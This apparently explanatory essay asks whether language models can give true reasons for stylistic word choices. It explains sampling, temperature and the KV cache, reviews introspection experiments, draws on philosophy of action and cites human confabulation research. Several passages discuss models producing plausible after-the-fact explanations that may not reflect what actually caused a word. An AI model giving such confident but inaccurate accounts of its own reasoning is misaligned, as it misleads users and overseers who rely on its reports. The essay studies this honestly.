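# Can language models say why they chose a word? Introspection and the true reasons for stylistic choices

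## How does a language model settle on a word?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly working out what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They can write poetry, and a reader can ask them why a particular word is there.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude, the company's own model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If a reader asked why it chose "starving" rather than, say, "ravenous", a typical reply (this one is invented) would be that "starving" is plainer and suits a comic rhyme, while "ravenous" would have made the line too long. That is a reasonable answer, and anyone could have given it after reading the couplet. Whether it also explains why Claude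 wrote "starving" depends on what happened in the model as it wrote the line, and on how much of that the model can still access when asked.

### From text to a list of probabilities

Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Suzuki and Wang, in *Probabilistic Language Models and Sampling*, describe one common way of choosing tokens as a compromise between keeping the sequence short and handling unknown words. A rare word may therefore take several tokens. The examples below treat every word as a single token.

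The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces the vectors with new ones. A small model has around ten layers and a very large one a hundred or more, according to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist in *information flow in transformers*. The numbers the model computes in these layers are its activations.

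*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two steps within a layer. First, attention mixes information across the text. The second step then transforms each token's vector separately. Only attention lets one token affect another, so the model could not write a sensible sentence without it. In nostalgebraist's example, the text so far is "Fido is a". Almost anything can follow "a", but "Fido", two words back, makes "dog" likely, and attention has to bring that information to "a".

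To do this, the layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all the tokens before it, turns the similarity scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the sum, and a poor match contributes almost nothing.

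After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. In an invented example, the text so far is "The night was", and the probabilities for the next token are 40% for "still", 30% for "quiet", 20% for "cold" and 10% for "velvet". A real list would cover the whole vocabulary, with most tokens close to zero. All the layers have run by this point, but the next word has not yet been chosen.

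### The draw

The usual way to pick a word from the list is sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the probabilities. In effect, the computer picks a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.40 the word is "still", from 0.40 to 0.70 it is "quiet", from 0.70 to 0.90 it is "cold", and above that it is "velvet". If the number is 0.93, the text becomes "The night was velvet", and the model computes a new list for the next token. The probabilities can change a lot in one step. In an example from Stanford lecture slides, the most likely word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" at 44%, while "the" has 33%. Once "all" is added, "the" leads the next list with 77%.

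Temperature, written T, adjusts the list before the draw. Raise each probability to the power 1/T, then rescale so that the results add up to one again:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives the same operation in another form, dividing the model's raw scores by T before turning them into probabilities. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the four probabilities become 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.30, gives the middle column below.

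| Next word | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| still | 40% | 53% | 33% |
| quiet | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| cold | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| velvet | 10% | 3% | 16% |

Temperature (T) changes the gaps between the words' probabilities but not their order. "Still" is four times as likely as "velvet" at T = 1, sixteen times at T = 0.5 and twice at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top word approaches 100%. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) warn that text becomes repetitive when probability is concentrated on too few words and incoherent when it is spread too evenly.

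Many systems also cut off the bottom of the list. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens. *Decoding Decoded* (2024) defines top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p at 0.85, "still", "quiet" and "cold" would fill the set and "velvet" could never appear. Systems cut the list because the combined probability of many very unlikely tokens adds up. Slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* illustrate sampling from the uncut list with the sentence "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel."

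Users of the newest models mostly cannot change these settings. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page in its developer documentation, lists fourteen Claude models that reject any temperature but the default and set top-p at 0.99. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message showing the same restriction for GPT-5 mini. So users cannot make these models' word choices reproducible by lowering the temperature.

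The last step is a random draw that happens outside the layers. If the same prompt is run twice, the activations leading up to the draw can be identical while one poem gets "still" and the other "velvet". The model's computation explains why "velvet" had a 10% chance when thousands of other words had almost none, but a random number determined that it was chosen over "still". The draw matters less when one token holds 99% of the probability, because that token will almost always be selected. The temperature is also applied outside the layers, so a model asked to estimate its own temperature has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how its text looks.

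### Where the preferences come from

The list comes from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to guess the next word across a huge amount of text. At each position in a text, the model produces its list, and the training program compares the list with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this word would have scored a little higher. Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with older n-gram models, which worked from counts of word sequences. With an n-gram model, anyone could look up the counts and see that "still" outranked "velvet" because it had followed those words more often. A modern model has no such table. Anthropic says its models have learned their own strategies, which are spread over billions of computations for every word and which the developers cannot simply read off.

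Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and on rewards for replies that people or automatic graders prefer (reinforcement learning). This material is far narrower than the web. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe it as curated for helpful, polished, structured answers, and they measured its effect on prose. They gave base models and their post-trained versions the same openings from human texts, including creative fiction, and kept only continuations of similar length. The post-trained versions shared fewer and shorter runs of words with a large collection of human writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 98.5% of their continuations, compared with 9.2% of the base models'. Neither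 test fully measures how human a text is, but the comparison held the opening and the model family fixed, so the gap, which includes particular habits of style, has to come from post-training.

We can roughly tell whether a preference for a word came from pretraining or post-training by checking where the post-trained model's top token ranks in the base model's list for the same text. If it also ranks first there, pretraining is enough to explain the preference. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports an earlier finding that the two versions agree at most positions and differ mainly on stylistic tokens such as discourse markers, so post-training is most likely to have affected choices of style. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), which used reasoning and mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning shifted more tokens than reinforcement learning did and picked up more of the surface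 style of its training text. But this comparison requires both models, and a chatbot answering a question about its poem has only one of them.

### What is left when the question comes

One turn later, the model's input contains the request, the couplet and the new question. From this text alone, it could work out a plausible reason for choosing "starving", as any reader could.

Unlike an ordinary reader, the model can also draw on results it computed while writing. As it writes, the system stores in the KV cache the keys and values that each layer computes for each token, to avoid computing them again. When the model processes the question, attention reads this cache. A token's entry can hold more than the token's identity, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out, because attention has already added information from earlier tokens to it. In a standard model, these internal states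 remain available after the poem is finished. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states formally that the states at earlier positions do not change when later text arrives. Even if the system discards the cache and runs the whole conversation through the model again, it gets the same results, provided the earlier text is the same.

In each layer, attention can read only what the same layer stored at earlier positions. As nostalgebraist points out, this means early layers read results that have had little processing, though many layers remain to work on them, while late layers read highly processed results with few layers left to use them. The finished probability list is not stored, because the model computes it after the last layer's keys and values. The relevant entry for how the model chose "velvet" is the one for "was", the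 word before it, because that is where the model computed the list from which "velvet" came.

Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, which complicates this. If a model weighed "starving" against "ravenous" in that reasoning, it might reread the passage in a later turn. For Claude, this depends on the version. According to Anthropic, Opus models from 4.5 on and Sonnet models from 4.6 on keep the reasoning from earlier turns in view by default, while older ones lose it once the user sends a new message. When the reasoning is lost, the condition that the text stay unchanged is no longer met. The model processes the couplet as if the reasoning had never been there, and the stored results may differ from those behind the original line. The user can't consult the full reasoning either, since the system shows at most a summary written by a different model.

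Models could therefore access their earlier states in principle. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does so through its stored keys and values. The researchers adapted concept injection, a technique from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model with 64 layers. They added the pattern for a concept such as "death" or "programming" while the model processed a fixed first exchange, removed it, and only then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Only the stored keys and values differed between runs with and without the injection, so the model could not detect it by rereading the text.

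When asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how stored states could carry such information, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Injection hardly changed answers to simple factual questions, but it shifted answers to some trick questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. In a separate test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the most favourable prompt, readings from a layer near the top identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Wording also mattered in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but there the same explanatory document reduced detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

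Lederman and Mahowald (2026) are more sceptical of such results. In their experiments on large open models, part of the detection was inference from how odd the prompt seemed. The rest seemed to be direct access to internal states, but it revealed only that something was unusual, not reliably what it was. They also argue that picking out the right concept shows that the injected pattern persists, not that the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this point. Anthropic called the capability "still highly unreliable and limited in scope" in its own Claude models.

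The stored results can therefore influence a later answer, at least when an experimenter has added something conspicuous to them. Answering the question about the rabbit is harder. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added their pattern to a third of the model's layers and knew which concept they had added, so they could check the model's answer. The preference for "starving" over "ravenous" is probably much fainter, and nobody added it deliberately.

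## What would count as the true reason for a word?

Nobody planted the preference for "starving", so there is no record of the true reason to check a model's explanation against. It isn't even obvious what kind of thing the true reason would be.

In an invented example, a user asks for a poem about hope, and the model writes "She kept her window open half the night / and searched the harbour for a single light." If the user then asks why the model wrote "light", at least five kinds of answer are possible.

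| What the answer cites | The answer for "light" | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw | The random number fell in the range belonging to "light" | Look up the number |
| The computation | Attention brought information about "night" to the end of the second line, which raised the scores of rhyming words | Alter the activations and see whether the scores change |
| The training | The training texts included many poems that rhyme "night" with "light" | Train a model without those poems |
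| The purpose | The word is there to complete the rhyme | Change the line above |
| The merit | One small light in a dark harbour is a fitting image of hope | Read the couplet |

All five can be correct at once. Training shaped the computation, the computation produced the probabilities, and the draw picked a word from them. The purpose describes the same computation by what it achieves. Only the merit doesn't depend on how the word came about. The image would be just as fitting if someone had typed the couplet by accident, although critics disagree about how far an author's intention bears on a poem. Merit is also the easiest answer for a model to give, because the model can find it by rereading the couplet.

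### A good reason and the actual reason

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If a corrupt Chancellor introduces the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, reducing obesity still justifies it but isn't her motivating reason.

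Some reasons explain an action without justifying or motivating it. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him. The fact that he believes in it explains the murder, and nothing justifies it.

In the case of "light", the draw, the computation and the training are explanatory reasons, and the merit is a justifying one. Only the purpose could be a motivating reason, and it is usually what the user wants to know. A model that replies by praising the image of the harbour justifies the word without giving its purpose, even if the praise is accurate.

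Othello's case also shows that people can state a motivating reason without mentioning their own minds. He broods on Desdemona's supposed infidelity, not on his own beliefs. Similarly, a model can say "because it rhymes with 'night'" without mentioning activations or attention, just as a human poet can say it without mentioning neurons. The reply can still be true, as long as the rhyme played the right part in producing the word.

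In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person's reason for an action is a cause of it. For Davidson, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a passing fancy or an aesthetic principle. In one of his examples, a man exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help. All of that could be true even if he exercised only because a friend had invited him. For losing weight to be his reason, Davidson argued, the desire and the belief must have caused him to exercise.

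Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, the movement makes sense. Davidson replied that the driver could have had a reason to signal, and raised his arm, without that being why he raised it. The pattern fits either way, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Many philosophers of the time believed that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. Most philosophers have since rejected his further claim that reasons are mental states, partly because of cases like Othello's, but that objection doesn't undermine his distinction between having a reason and acting on it.

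Davidson also points out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Similarly, we could establish that the rhyme caused "light" without a complete theory of how the model works. He also noticed that a reason may fit an action under one description and not under another. In his example, he flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler with the same movement, but he had a reason only for turning on the light. A model that writes "light" may likewise have had a reason to complete the rhyme but no reason to repeat one of the most overused rhymes in English verse, even though it did both with the same word.

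To have written "light" in order to rhyme, in Davidson's sense, a model would need something that works like a preference for rhyme and something that works like the information that "light" rhymes with "night". Both would have to help raise the word's probability. Meeting these conditions would not guarantee that the model could report its reason. Davidson thought that even people can be wrong about their reasons, especially when they have one that pleases them and one that does not. In his example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may be mistaken about which motive made him do it.

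### Knowing without looking

Davidson was arguing against philosophers including Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) starts from the question "why?" For her, an action is intentional if "why?" applies to it in a special sense, in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien calls this approach strikingly social because it begins with a question people ask each other.

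Many answers to "why?" give no reason in this sense. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives only a cause. The special question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question but has no reason to give.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. One of her examples is a man who directs a project that he cannot see. In another, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective's list is wrong, whereas the shopper's list is fine and he has picked up the wrong thing. Knowledge of one's own intention is like the shopper's list, because it guides the action instead of recording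 it.

A model that works out from the finished couplet why "light" is there is in the detective's position. It would be in the shopper's position only if its account came from whatever steers the writing. Then, if it meant to end on "light" but wrote "lamp", it would treat the word as the mistake and leave its account unchanged. It would also have to be able to refuse the question. For example, when asked why "searched" and "single" begin with the same letter, it should sometimes reply that it had not noticed.

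Hunter's *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* argues that Davidson and Anscombe were closer on practical knowledge than many readers assume. Davidson agreed that we usually know our own reasons without evidence. They differ more over what makes an action intentional. Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional refers to an extra feature that accompanies it at the time. There is evidence that some models represent a rhyme word before writing the line that leads up to it. This would largely meet Davidson's requirement, but on Anscombe's view we would also need to know how the model answers "why?" and whether its answers fit the rest of what it does.

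### Can a model have reasons of its own?

Davidson and Anscombe were writing about people, and *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues against extending such ideas to language models. It says that a model produces text only when prompted, has no will or intent of its own, and typically gets its intent from the person using it. On this view, the rhyme's purpose belongs to the user who asked for a poem. That explains the poem as a whole better than it explains a single word. The user wanted a poem about hope but had no view on whether the second line should end in "light", so any purpose behind that word was not the user's.

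Murray Shanahan is more cautious in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When people say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, everyone understands this as a figure of speech. Describing language models this way requires more care, because they often behave like people but are built very differently from us. Shanahan wants us to look closely at how such a system works before we say it has beliefs or intentions, though he does not claim that it could never have them.

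Others think it is enough for something to function as a reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that researchers can test on behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not have started the fire if he had been guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still have started it if the car had been certain to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

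We could try something similar with the couplet by having the user promise to add a third line ending in "white", which would guarantee a rhyme for "night" without "light". If the model used "light" only so that something would rhyme with "night", other endings should now work just as well.

*The Need for Nuance in Current Debates* (2023) supports this approach with an argument from pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that judges ideas by their practical use. We cannot inspect other people's mental states either, and we attribute beliefs and intentions to them mainly because it helps us predict what they will do. The same reason could justify saying that a model wrote "light" for the rhyme.

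Prediction alone seems too low a bar, since by that standard the phone would also have thoughts about the car park. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn, of someone who has a brute disposition to turn on a radio but sees nothing good about doing so. We could predict his behaviour perfectly, but he does not seem to be acting for a reason. A model that ends its lines with rhymes might be like him. A defender of the functional view could look at whether the habit responds to other considerations. If the model stops rhyming when the user asks for free verse, or gives up a rhyme that would spoil the sense, the habit looks less brute. A critic may still object that the model never regards the rhyme as good. But some philosophers believe that young children and animals act for reasons even though they can't think of their actions as good, so that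 requirement may be too strict.

We can check a model's explanation without resolving this dispute. If the rhyme didn't influence the choice of "light", then "I chose it for the rhyme" is false on either view. If it did, the explanation has at least identified a cause, but we still have to decide whether that cause counts as the model's reason.

### "Velvet" rather than "still"

Someone who asks why a model chose a word usually has an alternative in mind, and the right answer depends on that alternative, even though the word and the computation behind it stay the same. The rhyme with "night" explains why the model wrote "light" rather than "lamp", but not why it wrote "light" rather than "sight", which also rhymes. The meaning has to explain that choice.

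Questions about why a model wrote one word rather than another are called contrastive, and sampling makes some of them impossible to answer fully with a reason. Suppose a user asks why the model wrote "The night was velvet" rather than "The night was still", when "still" was the likelier word. The model might say that "velvet" is richer and less expected. That could explain why "velvet" had a 10% chance instead of 1%, but not why the model wrote it instead of "still". Only the random draw determined that, and the draw is a cause but not a reason.

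A reason can explain more of the choice when the model samples the likelier word. If it had sampled "still", whatever made that word likelier than "velvet" would help to explain the result. The explanation would be incomplete, though, because sampling from the same list produces "velvet" one time in ten.

Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and a submarine wanders into the mines at random, the spy did not intentionally cause that. The comparison is imperfect, because the spy's lost signal contributed nothing, while the model's computation gave "velvet" its 10% chance. Even so, Anscombe's "for no particular reason" would be a reasonable reply to the question about "velvet" and "still". A better reply would be that several words suited the line and the model picked this one by chance.

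### Remove the reason and sample again

If a stated reason made a difference, taking it away should change how often the word appears. Suppose the model says that it chose "light" because it rhymes with "night" and because it suits the theme of hope. A tester keeps the request and the first line, and has the model write the second line 20 times. Next, the tester changes "half the night" to "half the day" and collects another 20 lines. Finally, the tester restores "night", deletes "about hope" from the request and collects 20 more. These results are invented:

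| Version | Lines ending in "light" |
|---|---|
| Original request and first line | 18 of 20 |
| First line ends in "day" | 1 of 20 |
| Theme of hope removed | 17 of 20 |

Without the rhyme, the word appears in 1 sample out of 20 instead of 18, a drop that chance could not plausibly produce. Without the theme, it appears in 17, which is little evidence of an effect, because a batch of 20 would contain 17 or fewer about a third of the time even if the true rate stayed at 90%. The theme could still have a small effect, but reliably telling a rate of 90% from one of 85% would take around 700 samples of each version. On these numbers, the model was right about the rhyme, and we have no good evidence that it was right about the theme of hope.

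The tester resamples the whole line because its earlier words may already lead up to "light". "Searched the harbour for a single" would still make "light" likely after the rhyme was removed. Rare words are harder to test. If "velvet" has a 10% probability, it would appear about twice in 20 samples on average, and about one set of 20 in eight would not contain it at all, even if nothing had changed. If the developer provides the probabilities, the tester can avoid this problem by measuring how much the probability of "velvet" changes.

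Changing "night" to "day" removes the darkness as well as the rhyme, and a harbour in daylight gives less reason to mention a light. To separate the two, the tester could end the first line with "dark", which keeps the darkness but loses the rhyme, and then with a word such as "white", which keeps the rhyme but loses the darkness. If the rhyme is the reason, "light" should become rare after "dark" and stay common after "white". Removing the theme of hope from the request may change too little, because a woman watching at an open window still suggests hope.

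The test can also miss a cause that has a back-up. A hospital with a generator keeps its lights on when the mains fails, even though the mains had been powering them. Similarly, the theme of hope might have helped to produce "light" in the original poem, even if the rhyme was enough once the theme was gone. If two reasons are each enough, removing either one changes nothing, and the tester could wrongly conclude that neither had any influence. Removing both at once would reveal the mistake. In the invented results, hope was not enough by itself, since "light" nearly vanished while the theme was still in the request, but it may have contributed when the rhyme was there too.

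Sometimes several reasons are needed together. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough alone. If removing the tax deduction stopped her giving, that would not make it her only reason. The choice of a word may likewise depend on both its sound and its sense, so a large drop after removing the rhyme does not show that the rhyme was the only reason.

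A word that passes the test may still have been caused by something other than a motivating reason. "Night" could raise the probability of "light" because the two words often appear together, whether or not they rhyme, just as being startled can make someone knock over a cup without being their reason for doing it. The comparison between "dark" and "white" also helps distinguish this association from rhyme, but it cannot show whether the model knew why it wrote the word, because any reader of the couplet would have guessed the rhyme.

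## How well do human writers know their reasons?

When psychologists have asked people to explain their own choices, people have often given the wrong reasons without any sign of doubt. Most of these studies tested choices much simpler than a line of verse, but they challenge our tendency to assume that writers can find their reasons by looking back. A poet who wrote "light" may seem better placed than any reader to explain the word, having been there when it was chosen, but may still be wrong about the reason.

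### Ocean, moon, Tide

The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviews earlier research and reports several small new experiments. In the one closest to a writer's situation, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of them chosen to steer a later answer. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were expected to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight pairs worked this way, and on average they doubled the frequency of the target word, from 10% to 20%.

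Immediately afterwards, the researchers asked the students why they had given each answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs that had influenced their answers, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs could have had an effect, about a third of the students thought they probably had. These answers may also have been guesses. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students the pair had influenced by comparing how many gave the word with and without having learned the pair. The number of students who reported an influence ranged from zero to 244% of that estimate, depending on the word.

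Some students in this experiment may have explained their answers correctly. If 10% would have said "Tide" anyway, then learning "ocean-moon" made no difference to roughly half of those who said it afterward, and "it's the best-known detergent" may be a good explanation of their answer. Even for the other half, the brand's fame presumably played a part, since the pair couldn't have brought to mind a detergent they had never heard of. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have been right to think that something else mattered more. But all the students left out part of the explanation, and a writer could leave out the same part. A poet who read about a lighthouse in the morning might write "light" later that day and sincerely believe that the rhyme was the only reason.

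In another experiment, held in a shop, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because they were used to looking at everything before deciding. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it.

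People can also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some students read it as written, while others read versions that omitted a graphic description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, with average ratings less than a tenth of a point apart on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read the description of the crib believed that it had increased the impact. The students were explaining their own reactions as readers, but a writer who says "I put in the crib because it makes the scene more painful" relies on the same kind of judgement. That could be a true account of the writer's purpose even if the description has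 no effect on readers.

### The reasons an outsider would give

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason usually work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than consulting a memory of how they chose. They draw on theories they share with everyone around them. Suppose someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this account, he asked himself why people enjoy parties and found the obvious answer. He then quickly checked it against private knowledge, such as whether the guests included people he dislikes.

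This would explain why people are sometimes right about their reasons. When the real cause is also the plausible one, their theory leads them to the correct answer. The explanation can also be tested, because outsiders who hold the same theories should give the same reasons and be right or wrong in the same cases.

Nisbett ran this test with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results and had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would affect their opinion of someone. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship, and a negative number means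 the two tended to go in opposite directions.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate, at 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' reports were nearly worthless, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the estimate of an observer who has just a general description of the situation. A writer's explanation such as "I chose it for the rhyme" would not meet this demanding standard.

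When people explain how they got an idea, a plausible cause can displace the real one. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past. The person typically tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Asked how they got the idea, people made remarks like "It just dawned on me", and even under persistent questioning fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Maier first showed some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

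### Explaining a choice nobody made

The researchers in the word-pair study could tell that the pairs had influenced the group, but not which students. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden found a way to identify individual cases. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present the method as filling an odd gap, since no experimental programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work even though their article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies.

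Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant then picked up the photograph of the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

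Each person judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter switched three of them. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. The researchers then asked everyone increasingly pointed questions. Counting switches that people picked out only afterwards, even if they wrongly picked out other photographs as well, raised the total to no more than 26%. People noticed somewhat more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% were confident that they would notice such a switch. The Lund group later had shoppers taste jam and smell tea, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. In 2026, researchers tried this kind of test on language models as well as people.

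Some of the explanations could not have been true. A person might say they had preferred a woman for her dark hair when they had chosen the blonde. This is confabulation, a false account of one's own reasons that the speaker believes. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in the photo they were holding was solemn, so they still remembered part of their real reason after the switch. Many explanations, such as those that mentioned a nose or a personality, were too general to assign to either face.

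Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch. Johansson and colleagues found no significant difference in any of these scores between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the person had not made. The explanations were also similar in length. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but in only 5% of those explanations. Sounding sincere or specific was therefore very weak evidence that a reason was true.

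Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which people usually confabulate, even when they explain choices that weren't switched. The experiment doesn't establish this. The switched photograph gave participants misleading evidence about what they had chosen, which people who keep the right photograph don't have. The participants also had little at stake, and many of them had only two or five seconds to choose. An editor could run a test closer to real writing by quietly changing a poet's "velvet" to "silken" and then asking why she had picked "silken", though a poet who had spent a morning on the line might well object.

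### Asking the wrong question, or asking too late

In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Smith and Miller objected that the theory could not be proved wrong and that it defined causes in a way that put them out of the participants' reach. The word-pair study illustrates the second objection. The researchers found the influence by comparing students who had learned "ocean-moon" with students who had not, but each student took part only once and could not find out what he would have said otherwise. Smith and Miller also thought that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes, so the low correlations in the table are weaker evidence than they look.

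Adair and Spinner's *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the comparison with outsiders a confounded test. If a woman says she ate because she was hungry and a stranger guesses the same, their agreement doesn't show that she was guessing. Explaining one's own behavior more accurately than an observer does is good evidence of access, but equal accuracy leaves the question open. The paper also argues that participants' answers could reflect what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that this might have affected some of their results, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Wilson later accepted that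 the 1977 claims had gone too far.

A philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment by confusing the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper might have compared the stockings, found the last pair softer and chosen it for that. She could report this correctly and still not know that the pair felt softer because it came last. In the terms used for "light", she would be right about her motivating reason but miss an explanatory one. This defence works only if she made the comparison before she chose. If she first noticed the softness when the interviewer asked, it could not have been her reason.

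Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, concluded from the dispute that the timing and wording of the question matter. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. If they talk while working on a problem, what they say closely matches their thoughts. If they are asked later, their answer depends on what they still remember. When the question concerns something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought Nisbett and Wilson's participants had done this.

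Writers have to be asked to think aloud, though, not to explain their choices. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may have no direct access to their motives even while they work, and that asking for information they would not otherwise attend to can change how they do the task. Also, as a skill becomes automatic with practice, fewer of its intermediate steps reach attention, so an experienced poet may have less to report about a routine rhyme than a beginner who went through the alphabet looking for one.

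They also suggest how to tell a remembered process from an inferred one. Merely agreeing that you broke a problem into smaller goals proves little, since anyone could say so. But if people immediately describe a particular goal that was relevant to the problem and fits other evidence of how they solved it, their answer is much harder to explain without a real memory. By this standard, "I wanted a stronger image" is weak evidence about a poem, while "I had 'lantern' there for an hour, but the line was a syllable too long" is much stronger, particularly if "lantern" appears in the poet's notebook.

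### Listening to writers at work

Linda Flower and John R. Hayes used the think-aloud method to study writing in "A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing" (1981). They considered writers' later accounts notoriously inaccurate, partly because people's ideas of how they should have written affect what they remember. So they recorded writers as they composed and asked them to say everything that came to mind, including false starts and fragments, without trying to analyse it. One assignment was to describe their job for the readers of a magazine for teenage girls.

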